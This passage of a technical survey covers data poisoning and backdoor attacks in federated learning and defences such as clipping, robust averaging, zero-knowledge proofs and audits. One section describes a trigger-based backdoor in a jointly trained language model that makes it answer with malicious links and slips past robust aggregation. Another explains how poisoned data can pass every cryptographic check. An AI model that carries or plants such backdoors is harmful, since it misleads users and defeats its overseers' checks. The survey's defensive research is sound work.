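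The data-poisoning clients flipped labels, either by a fixed rule or to the class to which a stand-in model gave the lowest probability. They never saw the global model and prepared their data before training began. But each malicious FEMNIST client trained on 20,000 examples, made by pooling the malicious clients' data and adding noisy copies, while an average honest client had about 20. With batches of ten and five passes over the data, a malicious client took 10,000 local steps and an average honest client took about ten. The extra steps can lengthen the update as much as the false labels do.

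The table gives the accuracies in the paper's introduction, in per cent, under plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Altered data, 0.1% of clients | Forged updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper's results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, a loss of about 5 points from altered data and about 2 from forged updates, so the exact losses deserve little weight. The measure can also understate the damage because it compares the best accuracy each run reached in any round. A model that peaked early and then collapsed would appear almost undamaged.

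Most of this robustness comes from selecting clients at random. With 34 malicious clients among 34,000, a round of 50 clients includes at least one malicious client about 5 per cent of the time, or in roughly 24 of the 500 rounds.

Simple defences removed most of the remaining damage. With update clipping, the loss stayed below 1 point on all three datasets for up to 1 per cent of malicious clients, and robust rules that need more computation did no better. Capping the size of each client's dataset also helped against altered data, since it limits the number of local steps. In a separate test with 50 organisations as clients, flipped labels from a small share of their users had no effect even under plain averaging.

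Later work has mostly confirmed the result for untargeted attacks. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites a study in which false labels had little effect because averaging diluted them. But deployed systems may not use even the simple defences. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine industrial platforms for federated learning, only two of which offer a robust averaging rule. For the other seven, the relevant results are those for plain averaging.

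### Spam filters and malware detectors

Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, tested much larger shares of malicious clients. They trained a language model to recognise spam text messages and a convolutional network to recognise malicious Android apps. Each task had 200 clients, 20 of which took part in each round, and the server used plain averaging. Malicious clients flipped labels and left the messages and apps unchanged.

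When up to 5 per cent of clients were malicious and all their labels were flipped, accuracy fell by at most 0.14 points. Bi and colleagues also varied the fraction of each client's data that was poisoned, because an outsider who sends someone misleading messages cannot stop that person from receiving ordinary ones too. When 40 per cent of clients were affected and a quarter of their labels were flipped, accuracy fell by 0.8 points for spam and 1.2 for malware.

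Multiplying the share of malicious clients by the poisoned fraction gives the approximate share of all labels that are false. (It is approximate because clients hold different amounts of data.) Arranged this way, the results follow the total fairly well:

| False labels overall | Malicious clients | Flipped within each | Spam: accuracy lost (points) | Malware: accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
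| 5% | 5% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 40% | 25% | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 9.68 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 4.02 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 30% | 100% | 41.8 | 3.25 |
| 30% | 40% | 75% | 45.8 | 1.54 |
| 40% | 40% | 100% | 98.6 | 8.01 |

The bound on the global model's shift behaves the same way because it multiplies the malicious clients' weight by $q/n$. But accuracy does not fall in proportion to the shift. The spam filter lost almost no accuracy with up to 10 per cent false labels, then deteriorated quickly. At 20 per cent, accuracy varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points when all the false labels came from a fifth of the clients.

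The loss of 98.6 points is suspicious because the undamaged spam filter had an accuracy of 98.6 per cent, so the attack would have left it at zero. On a test set with about as much spam as ordinary mail, a model that guessed would still be right about half the time. To be wrong every time, it would have to learn the flipped labels perfectly, even though 60 per cent of clients supplied correct ones. A failed training run or an error in the evaluation seems more likely. In a smaller federation of 20 organisations, the same attack lowered accuracy by 50 points, to about the level of guessing.

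Forged updates did much less harm than flipped labels at these high shares. Three standard forging attacks never lowered the spam filter's score by more than 2.5 points, even when 40 per cent of clients took part. A Byzantine client could upload the same updates that flipped labels produce, so altered data can't have a general advantage. The three attacks were weaker because they keep their forged updates close to ordinary ones to avoid detection, which was unnecessary under plain averaging.

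### When average accuracy hides the damage

*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks that try to stop the model from reaching a reasonable accuracy from *targeted* attacks, which cause errors only on chosen inputs and keep accuracy high elsewhere. Backdoors are targeted attacks. A model with a backdoor can fail on every input that contains the attacker's pattern and still score well on an ordinary test set, which has few or no such inputs. Researchers therefore also report the *attack success rate*, which is the share of test inputs with the pattern that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

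Perifanis and Pavlidis made both kinds of measurement in their sketch experiment. They started with a model that was already accurate and trained it for 50 rounds under plain averaging. The malicious clients labelled their patterned sketches "donut".

| Malicious clients (of 10) | Patterned share of all training sketches (%) | Accuracy on clean sketches (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
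| 0 | 0 | 97.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 97.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 97.3 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 97.1 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 96.8 | 54.7 |

With five malicious clients, clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point, and the model misclassified nearly a third of the patterned sketches. An operator monitoring only clean accuracy would probably attribute the drop to chance. The attack's success rates were still rising when training stopped.

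Average accuracy can understate damage even when the attack adds no pattern to the data. In a second attack, the malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. When all ten did so, the model mistook 97.8 per cent of circles for donuts, but average accuracy fell by only 9.7 points because circles make up a tenth of the test set.

The number of malicious clients was a poor predictor of this second attack's success. Five malicious clients with half of all the training data had no effect, because they happened to hold only 21 per cent of the circles. In another run, three malicious clients held 64 per cent of the circles, and the model misread 12.6 per cent of test circles. The success of a targeted attack therefore depends on what share of the relevant class is poisoned.

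Perifanis and Pavlidis also tried FLTrust, which weights each update by how closely it agrees with an update computed on the server's clean data. It lowered the backdoor's success rate from 21.9 to 1.8 per cent with three malicious clients and from 31.3 to 4.0 per cent with five. With ten malicious clients it barely helped (50.2 per cent), because there were no honest updates to favour.

Shejwalkar and colleagues say that their conclusions do not extend to backdoors. Their appendix notes that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, while the untargeted version of the same attack fails even without a defence. An untargeted attack has to overturn what the model learns about ordinary inputs from thousands of honest examples. The model learns little about the backdoor pattern from honest examples because they seldom contain it.

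### Poisoned text from ordinary users

Language models can be vulnerable in the same way even when no client is malicious. *ProtegoFed* considers organisations that jointly train a model to follow instructions, using text collected from users or bought from others. Every organisation trains and reports honestly, but some of the users plant questions that contain a trigger, paired with answers that direct the reader to a malicious link. The trigger may be a few inserted words, a whole sentence or a particular writing style.

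In the main tests, 25 clients, each with 10 per cent of its data poisoned, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 rounds. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The researchers tested four kinds of trigger on each of four question-answering datasets. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on more than 90 per cent of triggered questions in 13 of the 16 combinations, and on 21, 48 and 78 per cent in the other three.

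Accuracy on ordinary questions again gave little sign of the poisoning. On one dataset, the model gave exactly the right answer to 74.8 per cent of questions after training on clean data, and to between 73.9 and 75.7 per cent after training on poisoned data. The largest drop on any dataset was about 4 points.

Robust averaging mostly failed. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean each left the backdoor's success rate above 90 per cent in at least 12 of the 16 combinations. These methods discount a minority of unusual updates, but here every client's update contained the backdoor, so there were also no clean updates to dilute it.

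*ProtegoFed* proposes a defence that runs on the clients' devices before training starts. Each client computes the gradient for each of its examples with respect to one small matrix in the last layer, applies a cosine transform to describe each gradient by its frequencies, and groups similar gradients together. Poisoned examples tend to form a separate group because they all train the model to give the same answer. Each client sends the centre of its largest group to the server, which groups the clients' centres and returns a common reference point. Each client then repeats the grouping with the reference point included and keeps only the examples in the same group as that point. The reference point helps clients that have few examples or mostly poisoned data.

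Filtering reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero in all 16 combinations and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 1 point. It found between 92 and 100 per cent of the poisoned examples. When it missed 8 per cent of them, those left made up about 0.8 per cent of the data. In a separate test, the backdoor began to appear only when around 2 per cent of the data was poisoned, which may explain why the success rate still fell to zero.

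This defence relies on per-example gradients, which the server never receives. A malicious client could skip the filter, so *ProtegoFed* recommends combining it with a defence at the server. The filter also fails when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones on every client and all come from the same attack.

The backdoor was much stronger in the text experiment than in the sketch experiment at the same overall share of 10 per cent. One likely reason is that the sketch clients trained only the last layer, whereas LoRA also changes how the inner layers process the text. The text experiment ran for twice as many rounds, too.

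### Why some laboratory results are far more severe

Bouaziz and colleagues wrecked training runs with 1 per cent of poisoned images, while 0.1 per cent of clients caused a loss of 2 to 5 points in the production-scale comparison. The malicious share was ten times larger in the wrecked runs, but it probably mattered more that the attacker knew the current weights and made new images for every batch. The attacker in the production-scale comparison prepared one dataset in advance, without seeing the model, and took part in about one round in twenty.

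The number of clients per round has little effect on the damage by itself. If the server selects twice as many clients, it picks a malicious one about twice as often but gives each client's update half the weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that altered data did about the same damage however many clients the server selected. An attack is stronger when malicious clients are guaranteed a place in the round, and many simulations guarantee places to a fixed number of them.

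Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server randomly picks 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker must control about 71 to have at least four of them selected 99 per cent of the time. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 1 in 100,000, but that figure applies to one particular client. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has at least one selected in a given round about 67 per cent of the time, and in five consecutive rounds about 13 per cent of the time.

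In their experiments, Chen and colleagues selected clients at random, made 1 to 10 per cent of them malicious and did not allow scaled updates. They also gave clients uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections. Attacks that had looked consistently strong under ideal conditions now depended heavily on the dataset and fluctuated from round to round. Several stopped working or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy. Because of the fluctuations, Chen and colleagues averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of the rounds instead of reporting only the final round. Most of the 15 or so attacks they tested forge updates, so the results are weaker evidence about clients that only alter their data.

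Researchers disagree about how many clients a realistic attacker can affect. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the limit for altered data at 0.1 per cent of clients and Bi and colleagues put it at 5 per cent, while Chen and colleagues consider up to 10 per cent for attacks in general. In *ProtegoFed*, all the clients have poisoned data. Part of the disagreement is about how the bad data arrives. Compromising phones one at a time is expensive, and even 0.1 per cent of Gboard's installations would be a million phones. Someone who posts poisoned text where many organisations collect training data can reach all of them without compromising any.

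### Which experiments measured the gradient

Most of these experiments measured only the finished model. Bi and colleagues report accuracy, and *ProtegoFed* reports accuracy, attack success and the share of poisoned examples found. *ProtegoFed*'s filter relies on altered examples having different gradients from unaltered ones, but the paper does not measure how far an alteration moves a given example's gradient.

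Shejwalkar and colleagues came closer to measuring the update deviation $\Delta$. On FEMNIST, they found that the length of a malicious client's update rose steadily as they increased the number of examples with flipped labels. For the trimmed mean, the distance between the server's average with the malicious updates and an average of honest updates also rose. Neither quantity is $\Delta$, because the malicious client's dataset grew at the same time as its labels changed.

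Perifanis and Pavlidis measured the cosine of the angle between each client's update and the server's clean reference. It averaged 0.39 when all ten clients were honest, 0.25 when all ten used the backdoor pattern, and 0.23 when all ten relabelled their circles. The clients were the same in each case, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the altered data, although the global models also drift apart after the first round. The poisoned updates still pointed partly in the clean direction, since at least 64 per cent of each client's data was unaltered.

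None of these experiments reports the gradient deviation $B$ or tests small distortions with true labels, the case that the bound $(q/n)L\|\delta\|$ describes. The untargeted attacks flipped labels, and the backdoors combined a pattern with a false label or a false answer. A researcher could easily measure $B$ in a simulation by computing the gradients on both the original and the altered data whenever the server sends out a new model.

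## Verifying the client's data and computation

The bounds for softmax regression assume that inputs lie in a known range, and every bound on the gradient deviation assumes that the client computed its gradient honestly. A server can enforce both assumptions without seeing the data if each client proves that they hold.

Such proofs rely on *commitments*, which are strings that the client computes from a number or a dataset and some random digits. A commitment does not reveal the data, and the client cannot later claim that it came from different data. The client then uses a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince the server that the committed data have a stated property, without revealing anything else about them. For example, a client can prove that a committed number lies between 0 and 255 without revealing the number.

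### Proving that an update is short enough

Secure aggregation prevents the server from clipping individual uploads. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) instead has each client clip its own update, commit to every entry and prove that the norm is within a limit $C$. The proof ensures that a client contributes at most $pC$ in norm to the average, but it does not verify any part of $(q/n)L\|\delta\|$.

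To prove a bound on the update's maximum norm, the client proves that each entry lies in a fixed range. A bound on the Euclidean norm is harder to prove because the cryptography uses whole numbers modulo a large prime. If the prime were 101, the update $(10, 1)$ would have a sum of squares of 101, which counts as 0, so its length would appear to be 0 instead of about 10. The client therefore also has to prove that each entry is small enough to keep the sum of squares below the prime.

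*Armadillo* (2025) turns the inequality $\|u\|_2 \le C$ into an equation. Every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares, so a client with a short enough update can find whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_4$ with

$$C^2 = \|u\|_2^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2 .$$

For $C = 5$ and $u = (3, 1)$, the gap $C^2 - \|u\|^2$ is $15 = 9 + 4 + 1 + 1$. If the update's norm exceeds $C$, the gap is negative and can't be written as a sum of four integer squares.

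*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) supports more general checks, such as a limit on the distance between a client's update and one that the server computes on public data. Each client splits its update into shares that reveal nothing individually and sends them to the other clients, who together verify a proof that the update passes the check. This works only if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. The table gives the resources each client used per round in a test of *EIFFeL* with 100 clients, ten of them malicious.

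| System | Entries in the update | Client's computing time (s) | Data per client (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lycklama and colleagues, maximum norm | 262,000 | 154 | 51 |
| Lycklama and colleagues, Euclidean norm | 262,000 | 157 | 75 |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | 1,000 | 1.3 | 13 |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | 10,000 | 11 | 132 |

Lycklama and colleagues used a machine with 16 virtual processors. On a weaker machine with two, the Euclidean proof took 514 seconds. The server needed another 19 to 20 seconds per client to check the proofs and combine the updates. The time and data required grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the sketch classifier, with 12,810 parameters, would need about 8 seconds and 4 MB on the faster machine. A model with 7 billion trainable parameters would need about seven weeks per round on the same machine.

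Both systems compress updates to reduce computation, but this lowers accuracy somewhat. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduced an image network's update from 273,000 entries to 10,000, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 7 per cent. Lycklama and colleagues used a similar method to compress updates to 40,000 entries, which cut the time per round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208 and lowered accuracy from 85 to 82 per cent. Secure aggregation alone took 21 seconds per round.

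Random checks also save work. For the maximum norm, Lycklama and colleagues let the server choose which entries to check after the clients have committed to their updates. If at least 0.5 per cent of a forged update's 262,000 entries exceed the limit, a random check of about 3,700 entries will miss all the oversized ones only once in 100 million attempts. Checking this sample instead of every entry cuts the client's time from 154 seconds to 9, but an update with a single oversized entry would usually pass.

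To check the Euclidean norm of a client's update, *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) has the client multiply the update by $k$ random vectors and tests whether the sum of the squared results is below a threshold. With 1,000 vectors and a threshold set so that an honest client fails with probability at most $2^{-128}$, an update whose norm is 30 per cent over the limit still passes about half the time.

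*PINE* (2023) verifies the norm of each client's update when the client splits that update among several servers. Such designs can be more efficient, but they require at least one server that does not collude with the others. Lycklama and colleagues report from discussions with industry that organisations have struggled to set this up.

A limit on the norm, or length, of each update stops the most drastic forgeries. In the experiments of Lycklama and colleagues, one client could insert a backdoor in a single round by scaling its update 30-fold or 100-fold, and a suitable limit prevented this. They recommend a limit of 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates, so that it shrinks with the updates as training converges. Even with this limit, a malicious client that took part in every round could slowly train the model to misread rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European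 style, reaching a 50 per cent success rate after 75 rounds. Lycklama and colleagues found poisoned data about as effective as forged updates for such targets.

A short forged update can also do harm that is hard to achieve by distorting data. In *OPFL*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who adds a vector to an honest gradient, chosen to pass the server's check but make the model misclassify an example it had classified correctly. On a small image network, the attack succeeded in 89.5 to 99.5 per cent of cases against four rules that limit an update's length or its distance from a reference. These rates overstate the danger in a large federation, because the test applied the forged gradient directly to the model, without honest updates to dilute it.

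### Proving that inputs lie in an allowed range

For softmax regression, both $L = \sqrt2 + \tfrac12\|x\|\rho$ and the gradient limit $G$ depend on the length of the input. The server already knows the weight norm $\rho$ under FedSGD, because it sent out the weights. To guarantee a bound on $\|x\|$, a client can commit to each pixel and prove that its value is between 0 and 255. Once the pixels are scaled to between 0 and 1, a 784-pixel image has length at most 28, which gives the earlier worst-case values of $L = 43.4$ and $G = 39.6$ for $\rho = 3$. The proof also excludes the extreme inputs that let a client steer linear regression with a single example.

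A range proof for pixels is the same kind of proof as one for the entries of an update. Lycklama and colleagues found that a client took 5.5 seconds to prove the range of 8,192 eight-bit numbers. An average client in the sketch experiment holds about 1,370 drawings, or 1.07 million pixels, so its proof would take about 12 minutes at that rate. The client would need to do this only once if it kept the same data throughout training.

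In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) built a less resource-intensive check for water plants that jointly train an intrusion detector. Their rules cover both individual sensor values and relations between sensors. For example, a tank's level must change in line with the measured flows in and out. A plant commits to a batch of 1,024 rows of sensor readings, the server's random challenge selects 32 rows, and the plant proves that at most a set number of those 32 break a rule. This took 12 seconds on ordinary hardware, and the plant uploads only an 806-byte proof and a 32-byte commitment.

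Checking only a sample of a batch can miss forbidden rows. If 5 per cent of the rows break the rules, a random sample of 32 contains none of them about 19 per cent of the time.

The system also does not tie the update to the committed batch. A plant could commit to honest readings, prove that they satisfy the rules, and train on other data. Nijsse and colleagues describe the system as a feasibility demonstration and acknowledge this gap. A range proof therefore guarantees a bound on $\|x\|$ for the data behind an update only if a further proof shows that the update was computed from the committed batch.

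### Proving that the update came from committed data

A *proof of training* provides this link. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to decision trees, sets out the requirements. An honest trainer must be able to produce a valid proof, and anyone who produces one must know a dataset from which the stated algorithm yields the model. The proof must also reveal nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments. Under FedSGD, the client would prove that its upload is the average gradient at $\theta_t$ over its committed examples.

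This proof ensures that the upload is an average of real gradients, each with weight $1/n$, as the derivation assumes. It rules out scaled updates, reversed signs and a false count $n_k$. If the training rules include per-example clipping, the proof could cover that too, and the bound $2\kappa q/n$ would then hold even if the client modifies its software.

Committing to a dataset before training also prevents a client from choosing new examples for each $\theta_t$, which the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues relied on.

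Proving training takes much more computation than proving a norm. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that VeriML took 16.7 seconds to generate a proof of training for a small convolutional network on MNIST with batches of 128, and 1.2 seconds to verify it. The same computation takes 1.5 seconds without a proof. Other models take longer to prove. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), clients prove only that they evaluated a model correctly on private data, not that they trained it. For a recurrent network, this took about 4.4 seconds per example on a graphics processor, or nearly three minutes for 40 examples. Under FedAvg, the client would need to prove every local step, about ten per round in the sketch experiment.

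*ZKSL* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay by generating proofs while training continues. The system is for organisations that hold different information about the same people and each run part of the network.

Su and colleagues audit a random sample of gradients instead of requiring a proof for every one. Each client commits to its dataset before training and to its gradient in each round. The system then picks the sample, and a committee recomputes those gradients by *secure multi-party computation*, in which several machines calculate on shares of the data without any of them seeing the data. A client that fails the audit loses a deposit. The server has to trust that the committee members follow the protocol and that too few of them collude to reconstruct the data.

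The recomputed gradient never exactly matches the uploaded one, because a graphics processor and the committee's machines round numbers differently. Su and colleagues measured the usual discrepancy over 100 honest training steps, allowed a safety margin above it, and rejected gradients that differed by more. In their tests, the audit rejected every forged gradient and no honest one. If the tolerance for each entry is $b$, an accepted gradient with $d$ entries can still differ from the correct one by up to $\sqrt d\,b$, so the bound on the gradient deviation increases by that amount.

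They estimated the computing time for 5,000 gradients of a network with 61,700 parameters, each from a single example:

| Method | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every gradient, by the faster version of Zheng and colleagues' system | 12,190 |
| Committee recomputes every gradient | 1,920 |
| Committee recomputes 10% | 192 |
| Committee recomputes 1% | 19 |

The comparison is rough. Su and colleagues extrapolated the zero-knowledge figure from the original paper, which used different hardware. They also left out communication, which can be a large part of the overhead of multi-party computation.

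With a 1 per cent audit rate, a client that forges 100 gradients has a 63 per cent chance of being caught. A 5 per cent rate raises that chance to 99.4 per cent. But a client that forges only one gradient has just a 1 per cent chance of being caught at the lower rate, and a single scaled update can be enough to insert a backdoor. Occasional audits therefore work best alongside a norm limit on every upload.

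### Poisoned data that passes every check

Boudou and colleagues recommend combining range proofs with proofs that updates match a committed dataset. Together, these proofs limit a Byzantine client to poisoning its data, which can do less harm to the model's performance on new data than arbitrary updates can. They also say such proofs do not protect against poisoned data.

A malicious client in the sketch experiment could pass all of these checks. It paints a white square in the corner of a drawing, which keeps every pixel value legal. It labels the drawing "donut", commits to the result, computes the gradient correctly and sends an update of ordinary length.

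Whether the audit by Su and colleagues detects a false label depends on whether the client introduces it before or after committing to its data. In one attack they tested, the client computed a gradient with a false label, and the audit rejected it because the committee recomputed the gradient with the committed label. If the client had committed to the false label, the committee would have obtained the same gradient and accepted it. Su and colleagues therefore exclude poisoned data from what their system covers.

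The range proof limits $\|\delta\|$ only to the largest distance between two legal images, which is 28 for the sketches. None of the proofs limits the poisoned fraction $q/n$, so it could be 1. The bound $(q/n)L\|\delta\|$ is then $43.4 \times 28$, or about 1,215, which is much looser than the limit of $2G = 79$ that applies to any legal images. A tighter bound requires knowledge of the clean input $x$. A client can prove facts only about the numbers it has committed to, so if nobody recorded $x$, the altered input can't be compared with it.

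### What could bound the distortion itself

Known relations within the data can limit some distortions without a record of the original. Suppose that every genuine row of readings satisfies $|a\cdot x - c| \le t$ for a known vector $a$ and constants $c$ and $t$. If the altered row has to satisfy this too, then

$$|a\cdot\delta| \le 2t .$$

The rule limits the distortion in the direction of $a$ but not in any direction perpendicular to it. On a test plant with 51 sensors and actuators, Nijsse and colleagues found that five such rules detected 12 of 35 recorded attacks and nine rules detected 20. Poisoning with recorded attacks reduced detection, and the nine rules prevented 78 per cent of that loss. But batches made by rearranging genuine recordings passed, because almost every row was still physically possible. The server also has to trust that the recording from which it learned the rules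 is clean. Many kinds of data have no such rules. On a boiler and steam turbine, the method found only three weak ones, and every batch passed.

Signed sensor data would provide the missing record. A camera or touchscreen with a secret key in its hardware could sign each input when capturing it. The client would then commit to both the signed original and the version it trains on, and prove that the signature is valid and that the two versions differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof of distance is an ordinary norm proof applied to $\tilde x - x$. For drawings with a tenth of their pixels white, $L$ is about 15, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would limit the gradient deviation to about 1.5 even if the client altered every drawing, provided the labels were correct. If training needs resized images, the client would also have to prove that it resized them correctly.

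The server has to trust the manufacturer to protect the signing keys and the device's owner not to extract them. It also has to trust that the scene in front of the sensor is genuine, because a user can get a valid signature by drawing the backdoor pattern by hand or photographing a doctored picture. The sensor cannot determine the correct label, so the label needs its own trusted source, such as a doctor's signature on a diagnosis. A client can still choose which signed examples to include, although serial numbers in the signatures would reveal omissions.

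Trusted hardware can also secure the computation. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so that even the device's owner should not be able to change it. The processor signs a statement that identifies the program, so the server can confirm that the approved training code ran without needing a zero-knowledge proof of each gradient. The server has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the isolation. However, the program trains on whatever data the rest of the device supplies. It can limit $\delta$ only if the data come straight from a trusted sensor or carry a signature that the program checks.

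In *zkFL-Health* (2025), a design for medical models, each hospital commits to its update, signs it and sends it through a secure channel to a trusted execution environment. The signature identifies the sender and prevents later changes to the update, but a hospital could still have computed it from altered scans.

A hospital could also commit to each scan on the day of recording. This requires no special sensor, and a later proof of training would fail if anyone had changed a scan since. The server would have to trust the hospital's systems that day, so this protects against an outsider who tampers with stored data but not against a hospital that was malicious from the start.
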